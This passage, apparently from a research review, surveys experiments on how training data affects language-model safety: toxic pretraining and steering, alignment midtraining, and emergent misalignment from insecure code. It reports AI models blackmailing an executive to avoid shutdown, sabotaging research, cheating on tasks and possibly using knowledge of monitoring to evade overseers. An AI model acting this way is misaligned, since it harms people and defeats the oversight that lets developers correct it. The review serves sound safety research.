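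The toxic text did little harm to general ability. The average score on eight standard tests stayed between 51% and 52%. When the researchers compared models at the same number of training tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25% 4chan text. These differences are small, and the models are weak, since guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

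To test whether toxicity had become easier to detect in the model's internal representations, Li and colleagues fitted a probe to every attention head, using 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The texts came from Toxigen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data. The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and the method for suppressing toxicity acts only on the heads whose probes are most accurate.

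That method, called inference-time intervention, is a form of steering that shifts the activity of chosen heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths, then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The last two columns of the table give the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each intervention damaged the model's general language ability.

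| Intervention | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
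| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but with steering, or just a polite prompt, it was less toxic. On Toxigen, the benefit grew until 4chan made up 10% of the data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic, though they were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

The result is less impressive because medium and strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss about twice as much as the comparison model's. Strong steering raised it by 0.61, which nearly halves the probability the model gives to the correct token in a typical case. If a cleaner direction lets developers suppress toxicity without disturbing other concepts, steering should damage the 4chan model less.

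It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (a loss of 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers fitted their probes to Toxigen texts, which may be why the 4chan model does so much better there. With weak steering, the 4chan model has an advantage on both benchmarks, because it is no more toxic than the clean model with medium steering and is damaged less.

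Ordinary post-training provides better evidence, since most developers already use it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model with 10% 4chan scored 13.0, at almost the same loss. Fine-tuning on good examples alone gave a much smaller difference, 28.0 against 25.8. With both methods, the best share of 4chan was between 10% and 15%.

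Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, at least 80% of the attacks succeeded on each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

The experiment does not show which property of 4chan helped. The 4chan models were trained on more text in total, and that text was informal conversation, unlike most web pages. A model trained with the same amount of polite forum text would have shown how much of the effect came from toxicity. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model, and for the larger models they inferred it from probes and from how well steering worked.

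### Rewriting harmful text with context

A developer who doesn't want to train on 4chan could keep the difficult subjects and change how the text treats them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this with 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining*. They rated documents from 0 (safe) to 5 with both a language model and a small classifier, and took the higher rating to miss fewer unsafe documents.

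The language model Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote documents rated 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm involved, which produced about 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching and racism to a child. The team turned documents rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons, and then rewrote those dialogues as articles about ethics.

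Finally, they inserted a special warning marker at about 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. When the trained model generates text, a program can check how likely the marker is to come next and discard the continuations where it is most likely.

All the models then went through post-training that included examples of refusing harmful requests, and afterwards almost none of them complied with such requests. To see whether this would last, the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics and tested them again:

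| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | Not given |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus warning markers | 8.4% | Not given |

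Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone made the model less safe than leaving the harmful text in. They think a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it never sees any. Their result fits that of Li and colleagues, although Maini and colleagues tested compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic language.

Rewriting lowered the success rate by about 10 points compared with filtering, and by 5 compared with doing nothing. Most of the remaining gain came from refusals, ethics and warning markers. The refusal dialogues train the model directly for the test, so their effect is weak evidence about whether context is valuable in itself. The team also didn't combine the same refusals with the original harmful text, which would have shown whether rewriting it was necessary. When they used the markers only during post-training, the success rate was about 30%, so having the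 markers from the beginning does seem to matter.

The protection has also done less well in tests by other researchers. O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of one of the filtered models by fine-tuning them, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered models. The variants were also vulnerable to prompts containing a series of harmful examples. Pretraining of this kind may therefore help against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, but it's not a dependable defence against deliberate attacks.

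Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, provide separate evidence that harmful text can help when it comes with criticism. They made six versions of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters by continuing its pretraining on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text for each. One collection contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The others included ordinary web pages, mathematics and writing about how AI should behave. After the same fine-tuning, all six models refused harmful requests about equally often.

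The models diverged at the next stage. Ordinary DPO, done with no harmful intent, cut refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the model that had finished pretraining on web pages and by 24.0 points in the model that had finished on drafts and critiques. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. The benefit also appeared in a second family of models, but only if the safety text came at the end of pretraining. It almost vanished when the added text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the training data that came before it. A developer might therefore need far more than 500 million tokens of safety text for a model trained on trillions.

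### How far the finding carries

No other group seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment at the same or a larger size. The work on rewriting and on critiques supports the broader idea that exposure to harmful text can be useful, but neither team tested whether it gives toxicity a cleaner direction in the model's internal representations.

The results are hard to extrapolate to larger models because the share and the amount of toxic text rose together in the experiment. If the effect depends on the share, a developer of a model like Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, would need about 590 billion tokens of toxic text to reach 10%, whereas Li and colleagues needed only about 2 billion. But Merullo and colleagues found thresholds in the number of examples rather than their share, and the larger model needed fewer examples. If toxicity works the same way, a large web corpus may already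 contain enough toxic text even after mild filtering. Developers should then avoid strict toxicity filters, and would gain little from adding 4chan data. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the best share by experiment.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes an alternative to training on more toxic text. The method estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. It reportedly reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with an uncensored model, and up to threefold compared with other methods such as DPO. Nobody has compared it with training on more toxic text under matched conditions, so it is unknown which gives the better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

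Results from other kinds of data are mixed. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering out unsafe images made image generators safer but, as with toxic language, did not remove the ability to produce unsafe images. A model trained only on images that four automated judges all rated safe still produced unsafe ones 13.6% of the time, apparently by combining elements that were harmless separately. Later fine-tuning on purely safe images made every model less safe.

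A clear representation of a property does not guarantee the ability to change it, either, according to *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026). Probes could use a model's internal activity to tell toxic (here meaning poisonous) proteins from harmless ones, but steering was less dependable.

The argument for adding bad data is much weaker for dangerous knowledge than for a way of speaking, such as toxicity. A model trained only on C4 already scored 41.4 for toxicity on Toxigen, so filtering had left much of the toxic behaviour in place, and a developer loses relatively little by adding 4chan data. A filter can, however, keep a model from learning specialised facts about pathogens. Adding text about pathogens might give the model a cleaner internal direction for the subject, but it would also teach the model those facts.

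Users of an open-weight model could also leave the steering off. The model would then be more toxic than one trained on clean text, with a score of 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts compared with 31.2. A developer might accept that for insults in return for better control in its own products. But if the training data included instructions on making a weapon, the developer would be publishing knowledge it wanted to suppress.

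## Text about AI and the behaviour of models trained on it

A web corpus contains novels about murderous computers, news stories about misbehaving chatbots, and a large research literature on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Once post-training has taught a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AI systems described in its training data. Developers therefore have a reason to care about such text even if none of it is toxic or contains dangerous information.

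### The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He also worried that such text could help a model get around security and monitoring. The same concern had led Millidge to propose removing alignment research from training data in 2023.

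Some evidence already existed, such as Berglund and colleagues' experiment with the German-speaking chatbot Pangolin. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites another experiment, in which documents about language models cheating on their tasks made a model cheat more, and documents about models not cheating made it cheat less. But these experiments each taught a single claim to a finished model. In the comments on Turner's post, a reader proposed fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI. The reply was that similar evidence existed, and that scattering such text through a pretraining corpus would be a more interesting test. Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

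The usual explanation of how it would work is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, because knowing who is speaking makes text easier to predict. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. If a model in situation $s$ acts as persona $k$ with probability $P(k \mid s)$, the chance of a bad action $b$ is

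$$P(b \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\, P(b \mid k, s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model responds to a prompt in the character of a sinister machine 30% of the time and a helpful assistant 70% of the time. If the sinister machine would blackmail someone in 80% of cases and the assistant in 2%, the model blackmails someone in about 25% of cases. If other training data halves the sinister machine's share to 15%, the rate falls to about 14%. Post-training also changes these shares, but perhaps only in situations that resemble the post-training data.

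### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that participants in the discussion had called for. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They compared three of these models with an unfiltered one, which started from the unfiltered pretrained model of *Deep Ignorance*.

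For the filtered model, the researchers used word lists to remove general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They trained the other two models on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. One set of these documents showed an AI behaving badly in a difficult situation, and the other showed it behaving well. Each document also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million documents, which ranged from research papers and news articles to film plots.

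The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, is always one that would be useful for many different goals. In one question, an AI designs its successor and has to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from books, articles and interviews about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions taken from articles, but not those in the 1,503 taken from textbooks.

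The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% |

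The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content and always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to what a model with no preference would score, and hardly suggests that the model had learned to behave badly. The bad documents raised the score from just below chance to about chance, and only on the questions they had been written for.

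The good documents had a much larger effect, and it is harder to dismiss because it carried over to the textbook questions. But those questions came from the same model, used the same format and covered the same concerns. On a personality test, the good documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed the five standard traits, such as agreeableness. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect was fairly narrow.

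The researchers also tried fiction. One collection of 881 million tokens contained old novels with kind AI characters added, such as a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. Another contained nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents written for the test situations. The researchers say the main reason may be that those documents closely matched the test, though many of the tokens in stories also go to scenery and plot.

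### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's. They fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, then applied DPO using 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained on good documents chose it 9% of the time.

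The model trained on bad documents ended up better behaved than the unfiltered model, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as in the 4chan experiment, early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training. However, when they added the bad documents only late in training, the harm survived post-training.

The good documents also worked when added late. Spreading them through all of pretraining gave a final score of 13.2% without a special prompt, while adding them in a short extra run at the end, with a tenth as much synthetic text, gave 15.2%. Adding them late would let a developer use them on an existing model instead of paying to train a new one.

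The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to between 45% and 47% for the models trained on good documents. Tice and colleagues call the loss minor, but it was uneven. Training on the documents throughout lowered the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%, and adding them late lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each model, so some of this may be chance. Training on good documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly more widely (see the next section).

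Tice and colleagues prefer adding good documents over filtering out harmful ones, because adding them had a much larger effect and doesn't require the developer to find every harmful passage in a huge corpus. They also think the good documents teach something that filtering can't. Many describe an AI considering a harmful option and deciding against it, while a model trained only on filtered data has read almost nothing about AI in such situations and so has no example to follow. Their results give some support for doing both, since the models with the lowest scores were trained on filtered data with good documents added.

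### The cause of Claude's blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where an AI agent controlled the email system. The agent read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of runs. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

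The evidence comes from two posts called *Teaching Claude Why*, a short one by Anthropic and a longer one by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). Anthropic wanted to know whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour or had failed to remove something the model had learned earlier. It ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model and found that the bad behaviour fell slightly, then levelled off, so post-training was failing to remove the behaviour rather than rewarding it. Nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools.

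Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more under other names than when the AI was called Claude. They infer that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and that once it stops acting as the Claude character, it relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In another experiment, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs with good values before fine-tuning it on general chats. The stories significantly reduced bad behaviour, although none was specifically about blackmail.

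These results are good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but weak evidence that it came from text about evil AI. Pretraining data also includes many accounts of people blackmailing each other, in crime novels and court reports, and the scenario gives the model a threat, a motive and a secret. The name experiment shows that Claude's safety training was tied to the Claude character, but not what the model fell back on without it. Running the same scenario with a human employee in place of the AI would be more informative. The effect of the stories is also weak evidence, because training on good examples could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful than the post on X, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

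In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which introduced the blackmail test, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the idea that the model is playing a part in a drama, but it is not conclusive, because a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

A direct test of whether stories of evil AI cause bad behaviour would remove those stories from a corpus and pretrain a model on the rest. Tice and colleagues came closest to this with a model trained on filtered text, which chose bad actions less often. But their word list caught almost a tenth of the corpus, so it also removed much other text, including favourable and neutral writing about AI. The experiment supports the claim that text about AI affects how small models answer two-option questions. It can't show which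 text is responsible, or that the same text led a much larger model to write a threatening email.

### Training that reduced the blackmail

Anthropic has much better evidence about what reduces the behaviour. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like those in the tests, using only responses in which the model did not misbehave. About 30 million tokens of this data lowered the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. Anthropic then generated responses with extra instructions that led the model to reason openly about ethics, and removed the instructions before training on those responses. This lowered the rate to 3%.

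A quite different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant answers carefully. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

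Training on the advice dataset also raised scores on a broader automated alignment test more than training on imitations of the blackmail test did. Anthropic concludes that training directly on a test can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

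Anthropic also trained base models on synthetic documents before the chat stage, much as Tice and colleagues had done. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories. In one set of about 12,000 stories, characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection of both kinds, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

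Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model acquires most of its facts from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may instead teach it that assistants make things up. But a model can learn to describe a character without adopting it. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so questioning a model about its constitution is an unreliable way to find out its values.

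Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is weak evidence about Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on imitations of the test. Later models didn't have that training, but they may have been trained on text about the test, which has been public since 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models pretrained before the test was published. Anthropic has since published simulated cases of other failures by AI agents, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

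### Whether the effects last

Between midtraining and release, leading models go through extensive reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and programming. Documents about good behaviour are of little use if this later training removes their effect.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning post-training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training that could obscure the effect.

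The models still came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, although the gaps were smaller and all three scored well. The order did not hold on seven tests of chat behaviour. The models trained on good and bad documents got similar results on five of them. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario but worse on a set of dilemmas about human well-being. No two of the three models differed significantly on average on tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and to cheat on impossible programming tasks.

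In the chat tests, both treated models did at least as well as the untreated one, and clearly better on blackmail and the dilemmas. The researchers suggest that either kind of document makes alignment more prominent for the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in later training. If so, a document's subject may matter more than whether the AI in it behaves well. Anthropic's posts don't describe a comparison model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, so it's hard to say how much of the fall in blackmail in its results came from the good examples and how much from training on any text about AI ethics.

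*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented world to test when midtraining fails. In this world, a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. In test cases where the charter and the price favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

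Then the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it knew and endorsed the rules about as much as before, so a developer who only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

It sounds alarming that 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens, but a simple calculation makes it less surprising. Compare the two motives as rival explanations of the fine-tuning data $d_1, \dots, d_n$:

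$$\frac{P(\text{charter} \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(\text{price} \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(\text{charter})}{P(\text{price})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid \text{charter})}{P(d_i \mid \text{price})}$$

Midtraining sets the first ratio on the right. An example that fits both motives equally well has a ratio of 1, so 8,028 of the 8,192 examples carry no information about which motive to adopt. Even if each of the other 164 favoured price by 5%, they would shift the odds by a factor of about 3,000. A neural network doesn't follow this rule exactly. In the reverse experiment, 2% of charter examples lowered profit-seeking from 92% to 46%, a smaller change than the rule predicts. But the calculation shows why midtraining on many tokens offers little protection against later examples that clearly reward something else.

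The researchers also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on examples that used five of the charter's seven clauses and measured how well the models followed the other two. Midtraining on the whole charter raised adherence to those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

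Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose the cheap crew. Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once. Their results for a rule about ships also may not carry over to a value such as honesty, which comes up in the rest of a corpus too.

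Later training can remove the effect of documents about AI without contradicting them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content, though the documents contained far more tokens than the questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following.

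### Introducing the character from the start

Minder and colleagues suspected that values added at the end of pretraining are too shallow to last. They had a language model write comments on about 10% of the documents in a corpus, split equally by volume between harmful and harmless documents. Each comment is a first-person reflection on the preceding text, based on a constitution and placed after a marker that signals a change of speaker. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training data. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on conversations in which the assistant speaks in the same voice.

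They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and varied when the comments appeared. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining, but both used the same comments and documents. The model trained on the comments throughout followed the constitution better and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas unlike its training data. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the models without early comments favoured learning and creativity. Adding the comments only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas.

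On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 in the larger one. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of data. Two models are also too few to predict what would happen in a leading model.

Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, comments in midtraining were enough and worked slightly better than comments throughout. Lu and colleagues similarly found that safety text protected refusals only when it came at the end of pretraining. Refusing harmful requests and weighing values in a dilemma may depend on different parts of training.

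The benefits also depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, in which post-training connects the assistant to the character from pretraining. They shrank when post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead. The result is limited evidence about durability because the fine-tuning was designed to support the character, which made it a much less demanding test than the reasoning training in OpenAI's experiment.

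### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team did after adding its documents:

| Study | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | General fine-tuning and DPO | A large effect on two-option questions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness | The lead over untreated models, including on blackmail tests |
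| OpenAI | Reasoning training without safety training | A smaller effect on two-option questions and little difference between good and bad documents elsewhere |
| Baines and colleagues | Fine-tuning with 2% conflicting examples | Knowledge of the charter, but little charter-following |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5,000 unrelated examples | No advantage |
| Minder and colleagues | Fine-tuning in the same voice | Better choices in dilemmas if the comments came early |

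Anthropic's reinforcement learning reinforced what its documents taught. OpenAI's did not reinforce the lessons, and the conflicting examples from Baines and colleagues trained against them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. Two models were trained on documents about different sets of values and then fine-tuned on identical data, and they ended up with different values. Midtraining seems to determine which interpretation a model adopts when later training is consistent with more than one.

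The size of the effect also depends on the test. Effects were largest when the questions resembled the documents, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and OpenAI saw them shrink as the tests became less similar. Anthropic's result is an exception, since its documents weren't about blackmail at all. Besides describing what an AI chose to do, those documents explained the reasons and gave a detailed account of a character, which may carry over better to new situations. The models might also explain why Anthropic's stories worked and Tice and colleagues' didn't, since a model with 6.9 billion parameters, like the one Tice and colleagues used, may not be able to apply a story's lesson to a very different situation. Nobody has tested this by training the same model on both sets of stories.

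The conflicting examples are perhaps the most worrying of these conditions for a real product. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and models can complete some of those tasks by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

### Dark stories and safety research

If text about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous, people who write about the danger might be adding to it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to readers who told the group to stop publishing scenarios for this reason. The group, whose scenario *AI 2027* was one of the sources for Tice and colleagues' test, doesn't consider the risk serious enough to stop. In the comments on Turner's post, one reader doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions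 of other tokens. Another expected people to use Turner's idea as an easy way to blame those who warn about AI. Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's announcement, "So it was Yud's fault?", and *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) reports that he added, "Maybe me too." "Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

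The experiments give some support to keeping text about AI in the training corpus. Documents about badly behaved AIs did little lasting harm when Tice and colleagues included them from the start of training, and in OpenAI's experiment they sometimes helped. A model also needs to recognise deception to report it or help study it. Adding good documents lowered misalignment scores much further than removing text about AI did, so a developer can get most of the benefit without deleting anything.

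Filtering the training data helped in the one experiment that tried it, and it need not silence anyone, because a developer can leave a text out without asking its author to stop writing. Some readers of Turner's post also urged website owners to block the programs that collect training data. Milder methods also came up in the discussion, such as gradient routing and conditional pretraining, which labels text instead of removing it.

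The case for removal is stronger for information that would help a model evade its overseers than for stories about evil machines. Tice and colleagues, who generally favour adding documents, give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A model could use these to work out when someone is watching, and adding stories about honest AIs would not remove that knowledge. They suggest a developer might add good examples, put natural discussion of misalignment into context, and filter out only the most harmful material. This would keep the novels and most of the research, and remove much less than the tenth of the corpus that they filtered out using word lists.

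## Small or harmless-looking datasets that change behaviour

Some training data changes a model in ways that the data's content doesn't suggest, unlike the synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, whose purpose any reader could guess. A few thousand flawed answers on one subject can make a model misbehave on others, and lists of numbers can pass a preference from one model to another. A few hundred planted documents can add a hidden trigger to a model trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text.

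### Flawed code and unrelated misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in a follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment*. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

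Most answers were still normal. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. A second model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

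Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests, and the other from the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The answers in the harmful and classroom datasets were identical, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have rated the two datasets equally. A filter for hatred or violence would have passed both.

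OpenAI researchers repeated the experiment without code, using bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss the subtle errors.

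Misbehaviour rates from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets under the same conditions and tested them on 3,202 prompts, excluding prompts about the training data's subject. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no effect. This strongly confirms that the flawed answers are responsible. But models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single score gives little information about how a dataset has changed a model.

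### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten with the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds in web text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. When they steered the original model towards the toxic persona, it gave misaligned answers. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misaligned answers.

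They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a persona from pretraining that gives bad advice, because doing so makes the training answers easier to predict, and that the model also takes on the persona's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

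So a developer who removed every villain from a fine-tuning set might leave the real cause in place. The result is weaker evidence about pretraining, where stories about villains may create the features in the first place.

Nadaf's experiment supports the idea that the persona exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, read the same answers twice, once as a reckless speaker's words and once as a careful speaker's, and extracted the few directions along which the model's internal state differed most between the two readings. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it is hardly a practical remedy. The evidence comes from one model, and in Nadaf's fine-tuning runs the classroom version of the insecure code caused at least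 as many misaligned answers as the original.

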